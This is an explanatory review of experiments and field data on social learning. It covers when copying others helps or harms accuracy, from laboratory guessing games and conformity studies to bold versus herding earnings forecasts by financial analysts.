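In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) turned social learning into an addition problem so that nobody would need to calculate probabilities. Each of their 168 students saw a private number, the number of heads minus the number of tails in 100 virtual coin tosses. She then had to state the sum of her own number and the numbers of everyone who had moved before her. She could see only the totals that earlier students had stated, not their private numbers. An exact answer earned £24, and each unit of error reduced the payment by 25p, to a minimum of zero.

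Half of the students moved one at a time. If nobody had made a mistake, the latest total already included all the earlier numbers, so a student only had to add her own. Students did this 75 percent of the time. They earned £18.25 on average, compared with the £16.99 they would have earned by stating only their own numbers.

The other half moved four at a time and saw the totals from all earlier rounds. In the second round, a student should add her own number to the four first-round totals. The third round is harder because each of the four second-round totals already includes all the first-round numbers, so adding them up counts the first round four times. The student has to anti-imitate by subtracting the sum of the first-round totals three times before she adds her own number.

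From the third round on, only 16 percent of answers followed the correct rule (35 percent in the third round and about 10 percent after that). In another 23 percent, students added up every total they could see. Still, Eyster and colleagues know of no earlier evidence that people anti-imitate rationally. By the third game of a session, the correct rule had become more common than adding everything up, although the students got no feedback between games.

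In one game, the first four numbers were −8, −10, −6 and 6. The correct answers in the third round ranged from −18 to −4. Two students added up everything they could see and answered −98 and −96. Another subtracted correctly and answered −12, which was slightly off only because two second-round students had made mistakes. In the sixth and last round, the correct answers ranged from −30 to −2, and the students answered −34, −1,654, −2,046 and −1,732.

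The student who answered −2,046 had applied the correct formula without error. But the formula recovers the original numbers only if everyone who answered earlier also used it, and they hadn't. The best answer of the round was −34, which was off by four.

Across the 21 games of this kind, the average answer in the last round was more than 600 away from zero, although most correct answers were between 10 and 70 away. Students earned £14.93 on average and would have earned £18.32 by stating only their own numbers. The gap was wider in the last three rounds, when they earned £8.90 and would have earned £16.60. Students would have earned the most by shrinking whatever they inferred from the others by 98 percent, which is almost the same as ignoring them.

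Some of this damage occurs because the students had to state a total, which has no upper limit, so an overcount in one round grows in the next. If the students in the example had only had to say whether the sum was above or below zero, all four in the last round would have been right. When people choose between two options, overcounting does harm only if the overcounted evidence points the wrong way or outweighs better evidence.

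Following others can also make people worse off when they move one at a time. After the third turn, only 17 percent of answers were exactly right, because a student who adds her number to the latest total also passes on every mistake in it. In one game, several students added up all the earlier totals, and the answers passed 1,800 before later students pulled them back towards zero. Eyster and colleagues also simulated a longer game of 48 turns, in which 81 percent of players used the rule that would be right if everyone used it, 11 percent added up all the earlier totals and 8 percent ignored the others. The last player would earn £8.26 on average, but £11.87 if he ignored everyone else.

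### Seeing more of the people ahead

If people count the same evidence several times, showing them more of their predecessors' guesses could make them less accurate. Dasaratha and He (2019) tested this in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* with 1,040 online workers. In groups of 40, the workers took turns guessing between two options, each with a private signal. The signals varied in strength and were right 69 percent of the time on average. Each person had a 25 percent chance of seeing any given earlier guess in half of the groups, and a 75 percent chance in the other half. People near the end therefore saw about 9 guesses in the first case and about 27 in the second.

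Dasaratha and He calculated how often people in this game would be right under two ways of reasoning. If everyone reasoned correctly, the last eight people would each be right at least 97 percent of the time with the wider view, so the narrower view could hardly improve on it. If everyone instead treated each guess as if it reflected only that person's own signal, the last eight would be right 78 percent of the time with the wider view and 88 percent with the narrower one.

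The real participants were less accurate than either kind, but seeing more of the earlier guesses did hurt them. The last eight were right 73 percent of the time when they saw three-quarters of the earlier guesses and 78 percent when they saw a quarter. The gain over relying on a private signal alone was twice as large when they saw a quarter.

Among the last eight, people went against their own signals 136 times with the wider view and 138 times with the narrower one, so the difference did not arise because one group imitated more. When they went against their signals, they were right 71 percent of the time with the wider view and 82 percent with the narrower one. Both figures are well above half, so giving up their signals helped these people in both conditions, though it helped less with the wider view.

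The harm from the wider view also took time to appear. People in positions 10 to 20 were slightly more accurate with the wider view (73.2 percent against 72.2), and over all 40 positions there was no detectable difference. Early in the line, a person who sees few guesses has little to learn from, and the people ahead have had less chance to copy one another.

Perhaps 27 guesses are simply too many to take in. To check, Dasaratha and He ran a second experiment in which the first 32 people in each group saw nobody, so that their guesses were independent. Later people saw about a quarter or three-quarters of these guesses, and now the wider view helped, raising accuracy from 68.2 to 72.5 percent. Among those who went against their own signals, accuracy rose from 54 to 69 percent. So people can benefit from a large number of guesses when those guesses are independent. (The second experiment's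 overall accuracy isn't comparable with the first's, because the people guessing alone were careless. They used their signals correctly only 82 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for people who went first in the original experiment.)

### A good signal against a long run

A follower can also end up worse off by abandoning better information than the crowd has. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, had seven players guess publicly, one after another, whether a hidden colour was blue or orange. Their signals were right 14 times in 21. Eight other players watched these guesses and made their own privately. The watchers' signals were right 12, 14 or 18 times in 21, depending on the part of the experiment.

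The public players' signals were as good as those in the simple game, where even a long run of identical choices favors that choice by only about 4:1. A signal that is right 18 times in 21 favors its color by 6:1. Blue was initially slightly more likely than orange, but the difference was too small to matter here. Someone with one of the best signals should therefore follow it even when it contradicts a run of public guesses, however long. The public players in the experiment did not behave exactly as the theory predicts, but their longer runs were still worth about two signals.

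The table shows how often watchers gave up their signals to follow a contrary majority, and how often following would have been right according to March and Ziegelmeyer's estimates. The figures are averages over blue and orange signals where both are available.

| Lead of the contrary majority | Best signals: followed | Best signals: following is right | Weakest signals: followed | Weakest signals: following is right |
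|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 24% | 53% | 60% |
| 2 | 19% | 33% | 82% | 74% |
| 3 | 36% | 33% | 88% | 74% |
| 4 | 49% | 32% | 91% | 77% |
| 5 or more | 53% | 38% | 94% | 75% |

Once the majority leads by two, a larger lead makes almost no difference to the chance that following it is right. But people with the best signals follow it more and more often as the lead grows. At a lead of four, they would have been right about 68 percent of the time if they had kept to their signals. About half of them followed the majority instead, which lowered their accuracy to roughly 50 percent.

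These situations were uncommon, since a very good signal usually agrees with the majority. Over the whole experiment, people with the best signals would have done better without seeing others' guesses, since they made the better choice 98 percent of the time before seeing any and 92 percent of the time afterwards.

The same crowd helped people with the weakest signals, who should have followed even a lead of one, but only about half did. When following was right between 50 and 65 percent of the time, they followed 56 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for people with medium signals. So the watchers trusted poor signals too much against short runs and good signals too little against long ones. This pattern could arise if people notice how good their signal is but don't adjust enough for it.

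The public players were more stubborn than watchers whose signals were just as good. When following was the better choice, the public players followed 55 percent of the time and the watchers 76 percent. March and Ziegelmeyer think this is partly generosity, because only a public player's guess can help anyone else. The gap was widest when following others offered only a small advantage, so a player gave up little by being generous. If they are right, some people who stick to their signals in guessing games know that they are giving up a little accuracy.

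### Sorting the watchers

March and Ziegelmeyer also asked whether individuals kept making the same kind of mistake. They grouped the situations by signal quality and the size of the contrary majority, and compared each watcher's guesses with five patterns of behaviour. They classed 32 percent of the 72 watchers as successful learners, whose guesses best matched the better choice in each group of situations. Another 36 percent were habitual conformists, who followed too often, and 31 percent were habitual dissenters, who kept to their own signals too often. One person guessed too erratically to fit any pattern.

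The types overlap more than you would expect from their names. When people held one of the best signals but a long run of guesses contradicted it, habitual conformists abandoned their signal 83 percent of the time. The milder habitual dissenters, who made up most of that type, did so 43 percent of the time, and even successful learners did so 17 percent of the time. The same person can therefore rely too much on a weak signal and still follow the majority too readily when holding a strong one.

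### Why long runs are persuasive

To find the cause of the excessive following, March and Ziegelmeyer ran three more experiments, varying the makeup of the crowd. In one, computers replaced the public players, and each announced its own signal, which was right 12 times in 21. The watchers knew this, so they didn't have to work out who had copied whom. Yet people with the best signals still followed the crowd half the time when the odds favoured their own signals by 1.4 to 1. Copying within the crowd therefore can't explain all of the error. People also overrate a string of evidence that all points the same way, even when each piece is independent.

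Next, the computers reasoned correctly, so they imitated one another once a cascade had begun. Each watcher had a sheet listing the computer's guess for either signal after every possible run of earlier guesses. If the guess was the same for both signals, it contained no information. Even so, as the lead against their own signal grew from one guess to four, the share of people who gave up one of the best signals rose from 23 to 53 percent, while the chance that following was right rose only from 27 to 30 percent. They now followed half the time when the odds favoured their own signals by 2.25:1.

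This result counts against the idea that people overcount because they can't work out what others were thinking, since the sheet had already explained that reasoning to them. March and Ziegelmeyer suggest a more intuitive mistake, in which people associate a blue guess with a blue signal because blue guesses usually come from blue signals. Someone who relies on this association will overlook the cases in which an orange signal would also have led to a blue guess.

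In the last experiment, the public players were people again. Participants with the best signals now followed the majority half the time when the odds favoured their own signals by 1.5:1, so they were less easily led by people than by computers that reasoned correctly. Doubting other people's reasoning helped these participants because they knew more than the crowd. But it hurt participants with weak and medium signals, who knew less than the crowd and became reluctant to follow short runs, which they had mostly judged well when computers made the guesses.

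The same classification of individuals gave very different results in the four experiments:

| What the watchers saw | Successful learners | Habitual conformists | Habitual dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (first experiment) | 32% | 36% | 31% |
| Computers announcing their signals | 54% | 14% | 32% |
| Computers reasoning correctly | 38% | 44% | 16% |
| People (last experiment) | 15% | 34% | 49% |

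Each experiment drew different participants from the same pool of students. The share of habitual conformists tripled when the computers started to imitate one another, so a participant's type depends heavily on the crowd, not only on character. It also depends on the procedure. The crowds in the first and last experiments behaved almost identically, but in the last one the watchers eventually had to make six guesses at a time, one for each possible signal, and the share of successful learners was less than half that in the first.

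### When the minority may know more

Brunner and Goeree tested Callander and Hörner's argument for following the minority by giving each participant a small chance of learning for certain which of two options was correct. Participants who could see the order of the earlier choices tended to copy the latest one, as they should under the theory. Those who saw only the totals should have sided with the minority, but they tended to follow the majority.

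According to March and Ziegelmeyer, the participants' choices were close to the best response to how the others really played, even though this looks like a costly error. The minority is worth trusting only if uninformed people rarely end up in it. In the earlier example with one informed person in ten, a minority of one out of three was right 71 percent of the time, but only because uninformed people always copied when they meant to. If they fail to copy one time in ten, the minority is right only 52 percent of the time. If they fail one time in five, it is right 48 percent of the time, and the majority is more likely to be right.

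Brunner and Goeree did find signs of such slips. Models of their participants' reasoning fitted much better when they allowed for random mistakes, especially if they also assumed that people expected others to make them. So their experiment is good evidence that people don't see wisdom in minorities, but weaker evidence that they lose much by following majorities.

### Copying when everyone has the evidence

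*Learning Through Imitation* reports an experiment in which people could easily have counted the same evidence twice, yet they still benefited from copying. Groups of eight guessed 20 times whether an urn held six red balls and four green ones or the reverse. After each guess, everyone drew a ball and put it back. In one version, everyone could see all eight draws. In another, they could also see one another's earlier guesses.

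These guesses add no information, since everyone has seen the same balls. A person who counts correctly can ignore them, and a person who treats them as new evidence counts some balls twice. Either way, seeing the guesses should not have made anyone more accurate. But people who could see them chose correctly about 5 percent more often, averaged across the rounds, and agreed with one another more. A guess shared by more than half of a group was right over 90 percent of the time in both versions, and slightly more often when guesses were visible.

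Only 234 of the experiment's 606 participants played these two versions. The 82 who saw only balls took part online, in three sessions, while about half of the sessions with visible guesses took place in a laboratory. This difference in setting could have distorted the comparison, but the online and laboratory sessions with visible guesses gave almost identical results.

Copying probably helped because people sometimes misread the evidence, and different people made different mistakes. When they couldn't see others' guesses, they chose the leading colour only 73 percent of the time in close counts. If seven other people each read a close count correctly 73 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about which colour is ahead 91 percent of the time, so their guesses are useful even to someone who sees the same balls. When people could see others'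 guesses, they chose the leading colour in close counts 79 percent of the time.

People also copied at the right moments. When one colour was far ahead, they gave almost no weight to what the others had guessed. They relied on other people mainly when the count was close, which is when they were most likely to have misread it and when copying a wrong guess did them the least harm.

*Learning Through Imitation* describes a simple model that reproduces these results. Each person looks at the count and at the last guess of one randomly chosen member of the group. With the values that the paper uses for illustration, she chooses red with probability

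1 / (1 + exp(−D / (2√n) − A)),

where n is the number of balls drawn, D is the number of red balls minus the number of green ones, and A is 1 if the other person guessed red and −1 if he guessed green.

Suppose red is ahead by 8 after 80 draws. Without the term A, people would choose red 61 percent of the time. With it, they choose red 81 percent of the time after seeing a red guess and 37 percent of the time after seeing a green one. If the count stayed the same, the share choosing red would settle at about 66 percent. Copying helps here, even though nobody in this model knows when copying is a good idea or whom to copy, because the guesses they copy also depend on the count.

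People who copied more were also more accurate. The researchers divided participants by their scores on a short intelligence test, and then by how much others' guesses influenced them when the count was close. In the lower-scoring group, those who copied more than the median were right 86 percent of the time, and the rest 70 percent. In the higher-scoring group, the figures were 91 and 81 percent. Differences in attention could explain part of these gaps, since someone who guesses at random will respond neither to the balls nor to other people. The comparison between the two versions of the game is better evidence that seeing others' guesses helps, because it doesn't depend on who chose to copy.

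In further versions, people saw only their own balls, so other people's guesses contained new information. People who could see those guesses were about 5 percent more accurate than people who couldn't in the early rounds, and about 10 percent more accurate in the later ones. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When everyone could see all the balls as well as the guesses, the larger groups were right about 10 percent more often. As in Dasaratha and He's experiments, watching more people helped when it brought more independent evidence, and otherwise added little.

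### How the crowd formed

Suppose a person's signal is right 18 times in 21, and she sees four people choose the other option. If those four chose independently, with signals that are right two times in three, their choices give odds of 16:1 in favor of their option. That outweighs the 6:1 odds from her own signal, and following them is right 73 percent of the time. If they chose one after another, each watching the people ahead, their choices give odds of only about 4:1, and following them is right 40 percent of the time. A habit of giving way to four people who disagree with her would help her in the first case but hurt her in the second, even though she sees the same four choices in both.

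What she should do also depends on her own evidence. Someone whose signal is right only 12 times in 21 should follow the four people in either case, and will be right about 75 percent of the time even if they copied one another. Imitation is harmful when the crowd agrees largely because of copying and the follower has better evidence. It is also harmful when each follower adds to an overcount that the next one accepts as accurate. Imitation is much safer when people can check the crowd against the evidence itself and copy only where that evidence is nearly balanced, as long as most of them still look at it. If everyone in the urn game had only copied, the balls would not have influenced the guesses.

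## Are habitual conformists or habitual dissenters more successful?

Whether habitual conformists do better depends mostly on how often others are worth following. In an experiment where following others was always a good idea, habitual conformists earned more. In another, where it was a good idea only half of the time, people who stuck to one approach lost money, whichever approach it was. Skilled people also agree with one another a lot without following anyone, so someone who usually sides with the majority may simply be good at the task. This problem arises when comparing people by habit, but not when comparing single choices.

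### Conformists and mavericks

Efferson and colleagues assigned the 70 students who chose repeatedly between two technologies to two roles. Thirty of them, in groups of five, saw what they earned after each choice, so they could learn from experience. The other 40 did not see their earnings until the end of the session. Before each choice, they saw only how many of the five students in a group had picked each technology.

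The five chose more or less at random at the start of each block of 25 rounds, but by the end they picked the better technology about 30 percentage points more often.

Afterwards, 28 of the 40 observers said they had tended to choose what most of the five chose. One said she had sided with the minority, and 11 said they had done neither. Their choices largely matched these accounts. According to the model Efferson and colleagues fitted, the 28 stated conformists chose a technology about 88 percent of the time when four of the five had chosen it, so they were conformists even in the strict sense. The other 12, the "mavericks", hardly responded to what the five chose.

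The more strongly a person conformed, the more she earned. Efferson and colleagues plot this relationship person by person and don't give group averages, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea of the advantage. If each of the five people observed picks the better technology 70 percent of the time, a majority of them is right 84 percent of the time. An observer who always follows the majority then averages 36.7 points per round, compared with 35.6 for one who copies a random member of the five and 34 for one who ignores them.

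The mavericks had no signals and saw no payoffs, so they could only guess if they ignored the five. This makes the experiment a weak comparison of conformity with independent judgement. On average, following was never worse than guessing, even in the first round, so Efferson and colleagues can't tell whether the conformists recognised that following was profitable or simply liked to match other people.

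### Copying when unsure

People who have their own information can choose when to set it aside. *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (Morgan, Rendell and colleagues, 2011) studied how 255 people did this in four experiments. In two of them, participants answered a question, such as whether two pictures showed the same shape from different angles, and rated their confidence. They then saw the answers of 4 to 12 other people and could change their own.

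Participants were more likely to switch to a majority that disagreed with them if it was lopsided and if they had little confidence in their first answer. Low-confidence answers were also more likely to be wrong, so the people who switched tended to be those who had started with a wrong answer.

In the other two experiments, participants chose between working on a problem, which reduced their bonus, and seeing other people's answers. They chose other people's answers more often when they knew the problem was hard or expensive to work on. With practice, they earned more from their own attempts and became less willing to rely on one or three other people, though they remained as willing to rely on five. When they could copy only one person and knew that person's rank, they mostly copied high-ranking people, who were in fact better at the task.

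Morgan and colleagues conclude that using social information led people to better decisions and higher payoffs, but their evidence is somewhat indirect. In the first two experiments, the researchers made up most of the answers that participants saw. Participants knew that some answers weren't genuine, and only the genuine ones affected their pay. Whether switching answers led participants to the right one therefore depended largely on what the researchers had made up. Hard problems also didn't always make copying more valuable. People working alone earned less on hard problems when they compared the lengths of lines, but not when they compared shapes. So the experiments show that people mostly copied when copying should help, but not that the people who copied most were the most successful.

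If judging when to copy is part of general ability, people who do well on intelligence tests might copy differently. Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016) tested this with 74 people in Vancouver in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*. Participants looked for the longest of several lines, saw what the rest of their group had chosen, and could then change their answers. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of visual reasoning changed their answers 4 percentage points less often in one experiment and 2 points less often in another.

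The researchers also measured how sharply each person's chance of choosing a line rose as more people chose it. This sensitivity was greatest among the lowest and highest scorers and weaker among those in between. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that high scorers used other people's answers strategically, relying on them less often but responding more decisively to a clear majority when they did.

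If so, the strategy helped them little. People with higher scores chose only slightly better lines, both before and after seeing the group's answers, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With 74 people, a U-shaped pattern also depends heavily on the few at either end. Personality, cultural background and self-reported prestige didn't reliably predict who copied. Together, all the main traits, including test scores, explained only about 9 percent of the variation in how often people changed their answers.

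### Choosing the same source every time

To measure how much a fixed habit harms decisions, a researcher needs to observe the same person both when following others is a good idea and when it isn't. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) did this in *Lone wolf or herd animal?* with 144 students in groups of nine. In each round, every student received a private signal, right 70 percent of the time, and guessed which of two states, X or Y, was true. The state then either stayed the same or changed. Before guessing again, each student could see either a new private signal or the first guesses of the other eight, but not both.

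If everyone follows the first signal, the majority of the nine is right with probability Q, which is about 90 percent. If the state stays the same with probability p, the chance that the majority's first guess is right about the new state is

pQ + (1 − p)(1 − Q).

When p is 0.9, the majority's guess is right 82 percent of the time, so a student should look at the others' guesses and follow the majority. When p is 0.6, it is right 58 percent of the time, and a new signal is better. In a third version, p was 0.1, so the majority's guess was usually out of date. The best policy was to check the majority's guess and choose the opposite, which was also right 82 percent of the time.

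Every student played 48 rounds with p at 0.6 and another 48 with p at either 0.9 or 0.1. They knew the value of p, and after each round they saw the true state and the information they hadn't chosen. A student who always chose the private signal and followed it would be right 70 percent of the time. One who always chose the others' guesses and used them correctly would also average 70 percent, with 82 percent in one half of the session and 58 percent in the other. Switching to the better source in each half would raise the average to 76 percent.

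| Habit | Share of students | Expected success rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly chose private signals ("lone wolves") | 19.4% | 65.5% | 20.3% |
| Mostly chose others' guesses ("herd animals") | 17.4% | 68.7% | 14.1% |
| No strong preference | 63.2% | 73.1% | 5.7% |

"Mostly" means at least about three-quarters of the time. Loss is measured on a scale from the worst possible policy to the best, which has a loss of zero. Seventeen students chose the same source all 96 times, even though the feedback kept showing them what they would have learned from the other source.

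The lone wolves lost more than the herd animals, but this isn't good evidence that habitually choosing private information is worse. A student who always picked the same source, whichever it was, and used it correctly would lose about 12 percent. Duffy and colleagues found that lone wolves were more likely to choose a source and then go against it, which explains at least part of the difference.

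The two habits are equally successful in this experiment, as copying and learning are in Rogers's model, but only because the researchers chose values of p that made them so. If p had been 0.9 throughout, a perfect herd animal would have been right 82 percent of the time and a perfect lone wolf 70 percent. If it had been 0.6 throughout, the lone wolf would have been ahead by 12 percentage points. Someone who watched only half of a session could therefore mistake either habit for good judgement, depending on which half they saw.

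A herd animal in this sense, someone who always consults other people, can still be a habitual dissenter if she has reason to think that their guesses are out of date. When the state usually changed, students looked at the others' guesses and chose the opposite 76 percent of the time, and looked and followed them only 3 percent of the time.

### How lasting the habits are

The evidence is mixed on whether people fall into distinct types, habitual conformists and habitual dissenters. When Efferson and colleagues estimated how strongly each of their 40 observers conformed, the estimates were spread out and didn't form two clusters. Morgan and colleagues likewise found a continuum from conformists to mavericks. Their participants followed majorities disproportionately only when they had little confidence and saw many other people's answers, so the same person could be a strict conformist on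 one question but not on the next.

Duffy and colleagues make a stronger case that persistent habits exist. They found that the quantal response model of random mistakes predicted the students' average behaviour well but couldn't account for people who kept to one source throughout. They also found lone wolves and herd animals when they reanalysed data from earlier guessing games.

Still, these sessions lasted at most about two hours, and participants faced similar problems throughout. A person who ignores others when guessing the state of an imaginary world may follow them closely when choosing a pension. In March and Ziegelmeyer's experiments, the share of habitual conformists depended heavily on the kind of crowd.

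Experience may also shape these habits. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that people can learn strategies such as copying the majority through ordinary learning from rewards, without a separate built-in rule for each. In the evolutionary model van den Berg, Vu and Molleman (2024) present in *Unpredictable benefits of social information*, natural selection favours individuals who adjust their reliance on social information as they develop when its usefulness is unpredictable. Individuals can then end up with different habits.

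If this is right, following others has worked for many habitual conformists. Their success would then partly reflect where they learned the habit, and someone with a different history might do badly by adopting it.

### Agreeing without following

Outside these experiments, researchers often know only how frequently each person agreed with everyone else. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) shows that people who agree more with others tend to be more accurate, even if nobody has seen anyone else's answer.

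Suppose two doctors judge the same scans separately, and each has to say whether cancer is present. They agree when both are right and when both are wrong. If one is right with probability a and the other with probability b, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If the second doctor is right 80 percent of the time, a first doctor who is right 90 percent of the time will agree with her on 74 percent of scans, and one who is right only 60 percent of the time will agree with her on 56 percent. Good judges agree because both respond to the truth, whereas poor judges make mistakes on different scans. In general, if the second doctor is right with probability b, each percentage-point increase in the first doctor's accuracy raises agreement by 2b − 1 percentage points, which is positive as long as the second doctor does better than a coin toss.

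In practice, nobody may know which doctors beat a coin toss. Kurvers and colleagues therefore measure each person's average agreement with everyone else in the group, which works if the group as a whole is right more than half the time. They tested the method on four sets of judgements for which the right answers later became known:

| Judges | Cases | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
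|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 geopolitical events | 0.84 |
| 99 members of the public | 1,000 questions about which of two cities is larger | 0.84 |

These are rank correlations, so a value of 1 would mean that ordering people by agreement also orders them perfectly by accuracy. About 20 to 30 judgements per person were enough to pick out the better judges. (The forecasts came from a project that included team competitions, so some of those forecasters may have influenced one another.)

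These records alone don't show that conforming makes people more successful, because the theory predicts the same correlation between agreement and success in a group whose members have never met. A radiologist who often disagrees with her colleagues is probably less skilled than they are, rather than too independent. If she began to copy them because she knew the hospital would judge her by her agreement, she would agree more often, but her agreement would no longer be evidence of her skill.

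The method also fails where dissent matters most. Kurvers and colleagues separate "kind" cases, which most people get right, from "wicked" ones, which most people get wrong. People who agreed more with others were more accurate on kind cases but not on wicked ones. A hospital could use agreement to find doctors who are better on average, but these doctors wouldn't necessarily catch the cancers that most of their colleagues miss.

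Shared mistakes can reverse the relationship. Suppose six doctors out of ten learned from the same flawed textbook and always give the same answer as each other, which is right 60 percent of the time. The other four judge independently and are right 80 percent of the time. On average, the six agree with their colleagues on 80 percent of cases and the four on 60 percent, so ranking the doctors by agreement would put the less accurate ones first. Kurvers and colleagues warn that such patterns are possible but saw no sign of them in their data.

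To measure social influence, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared the estimates people gave before and after seeing other people's answers. They randomly assigned participants to a network in which everyone had equal influence, a network with one central person, or a control group. People whose first estimates were more accurate revised them less towards the group.

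A group can become more accurate when its most accurate members revise their estimates less than the others do. Suppose the true value is 100 and four people estimate 100, 120, 140 and 160, for an average of 130. If they all move halfway to the average, it stays at 130. If the most accurate person doesn't move and the other three do, it falls to about 126. Becker and colleagues found that group averages improved in networks where everyone had equal influence. In networks with one central person, the result depended heavily on that person, and the group was more likely to get worse.

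The accurate people made their first estimates before any influence, so holding firm probably didn't make them accurate. They may have had some sense of how good their estimates were, as the confident participants did in the experiments by Morgan and colleagues.

Whether conformists or dissenters seem to do better can therefore depend on how a researcher measures conformity. A researcher who measures how often people agree with the majority will usually find that conformists are more accurate, but one who measures how far people change their answers after seeing the majority may find that those who change least are more accurate.

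### When the right answer changes

Following the majority is most dangerous just after circumstances change, because the majority is still doing what used to work. Efferson and colleagues point out that a majority exaggerates whatever tendency its members have. If each of five people is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of them is right 68 percent of the time. If a change reduces each person's accuracy to 40 percent, the majority's accuracy falls to 32 percent.

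In *Conformity and Group Performance*, Abofol, Erev and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2023) had 240 students choose between two buttons for 100 rounds, some alone and others in groups of three. Each choice won 7 points or lost 5. For the first 60 rounds, one button won 90 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. The better button's chance of winning then dropped to 50 percent, which made it the worse one. The students knew that the chances might change, but not when.

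The three members of each group chose a button separately, and the majority's choice determined the payoff for all of them. Everyone then saw each button's payoff. In half of the groups, the researchers also gave members an extra point for being in the majority and took two points from anyone who was outvoted. Because they assigned this treatment at random, differences in ability between conformists and dissenters can't easily explain the results.

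| | Chose the better button, rounds 1–60 | Chose the better button, rounds 61–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 62.7% | 54.3% |
| Individuals with a list of past results | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| Groups with no reward for agreeing | 69.4% | 53.5% |
| Groups with a reward for agreeing | 79.2% | 37.2% |

The groups rewarded for agreeing did best before the change, but their lead over the other groups was small enough to be due to chance. After the change, their performance fell more than that of the other groups, by a margin too large to be due to chance. They were also slow to recover, and 40 rounds later, at the end of the game, they still picked the better button only about half the time.

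Before the change, a member who disagreed with the other two was usually wrong, but immediately afterwards she was right more than 60 percent of the time. Members of the groups with no reward responded sensibly to this. Being outvoted made them somewhat more likely to switch buttons before the change, but had little effect afterwards. In the groups with a reward, being outvoted made members much more likely to switch both before and after the change.

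The whole group bore the loss, since all three members received the same payoff from the button. In the last 40 rounds, each choice of the wrong button reduced every member's payoff by an average of 2.4 points. The member who noticed the change first did even worse. Unless another member joined her, her vote didn't change the group's choice, and she finished the round 3 points behind the other two. So within a group, conformists earned more than a dissenter who was right, but the group earned less than groups that didn't punish dissent.

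Excluding the rewards and fines, the observed choices imply that the pressure to agree raised each member's score by about 14 points over the first 60 rounds and lowered it by about 16 over the last 40. The groups with the reward might have scored higher overall if the buttons had changed a little later, but would probably have been much further behind if the buttons had changed twice.

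## Are bold professional forecasts more accurate than those near the consensus?

In American data, analysts who move away from the consensus predict company earnings more accurately than those who move towards it, even though they tend to move too far. Researchers using British data have found that those who move towards the consensus are more accurate. When a forecasting website hid other people's forecasts from randomly chosen users, those users became slightly less accurate. These results can all be true, because people who choose to depart from the consensus often know more than people who can't see others' forecasts.

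### A record of forecasts and outcomes

Companies listed on American stock exchanges report their earnings every quarter, and analysts at brokerage firms try to predict the figure, usually as earnings per share. Each forecast carries the analyst's name and a date. Analysts can see the consensus, which is an average of the forecasts outstanding at the time, and the company later announces the true figure. Researchers can therefore classify each analyst by the consensus on the day of the forecast rather than by one that formed afterwards.

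Much of this research uses the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System (I/B/E/S), a commercial database of individual analysts' forecasts. Yin and Zhang's *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, for example, uses its records for 1991 to 2007. Chen and Jiang use a similar database from the research firm Zacks, with 1,367,599 forecasts that 5,306 analysts made between 1985 and 2001.

These records are harder to interpret than those of a guessing game. Managers sometimes adjust reported earnings to meet analysts' forecasts, so the forecasts can influence the outcome they predict. Chen and Jiang got very similar results when they left out forecasts from the last 30 days, which managers have the most reason to aim at. Analysts also have goals other than accuracy. *Classifying Forecasts* (Drake, Moon and Warren, 2024) cites a survey in which analysts ranked accuracy last among nine possible influences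 on their pay.

### Bold and herding forecasts

*Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) classifies a forecast as bold if it is above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding otherwise. If an analyst's last forecast was $1.00 a share and the consensus is $1.20, a new forecast of $1.25 or $0.95 is bold, and one of $1.10 is herding.

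This rule classifies forecasts by the direction of the revision, not by their distance from the consensus. A revision from $1.00 to $1.21 is bold, although the new forecast is only a cent from the consensus. Two analysts can publish the same forecast on the same day and be classified differently, because $1.10 is herding for an analyst whose last forecast was $1.00 but bold for one whose last forecast was $1.15.

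Clement and Tse found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate in the past, worked for a large brokerage or had more experience, and less likely if they covered many industries.

Bold forecasts need not be more accurate, even if bold analysts reason well. In the guessing game, a person whose signal agrees with the majority is more likely to be right, but numerical forecasts needn't work that way. If a forecaster correctly weights the consensus and her private estimate, and the errors in the two are independent and follow bell curves, her expected error is the same however far her forecast is from the consensus. So bold forecasts can only be more accurate if bold forecasters have better information at the time, or if those who herd use their information less well.

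Clement and Tse found some evidence that analysts use information poorly when they make herding revisions. The size of a revision was more closely related to the remaining error when the revision was herding than when it was bold. They conclude that bold forecasts include more of what the analyst privately knows.

### Better informed or just later?

Bold forecasts might also be more accurate because they are newer. Suppose bold and herding forecasts alike are off by 10 cents on average before a company gives earnings guidance and by 5 cents afterwards. If 60 percent of bold forecasts and 40 percent of herding ones come after the guidance, bold forecasts are off by 7 cents on average and herding ones by 8. Boldness then seems to improve accuracy, even though it makes no difference among forecasts made before the guidance or among those made after it.

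Timing can have a large effect on accuracy. Zhi Da and Xing Huang report in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* that on Estimize, the website where the public forecasts earnings, forecasts from the last three days before an announcement were about 1.2 cents more accurate than earlier forecasts of the same earnings. For comparison, the crowd's average forecast was typically off by about 3 cents.

Chen and Jiang partly avoid this problem by comparing each forecast with the consensus at the time. They measure an analyst's ability by how often adding the analyst's forecast to the consensus would have moved it towards the actual earnings. Analysts who scored well also tended to make forecasts further from the consensus than others who covered the same company. The correlation was only 0.18, so distance from the consensus is a weak guide to ability, but this relationship doesn't depend on comparing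 late forecasts with early ones.

If most of the forecasts in a consensus are a month old, a new forecast can be more accurate just because it includes more recent news. Chen and Jiang therefore repeated their main tests with a consensus estimated from the public information available at the time, and got similar results. Stale forecasts are thus unlikely to explain their findings on how analysts weight information, but these tests don't show how much of Clement and Tse's accuracy gap comes from timing.

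### How far analysts go

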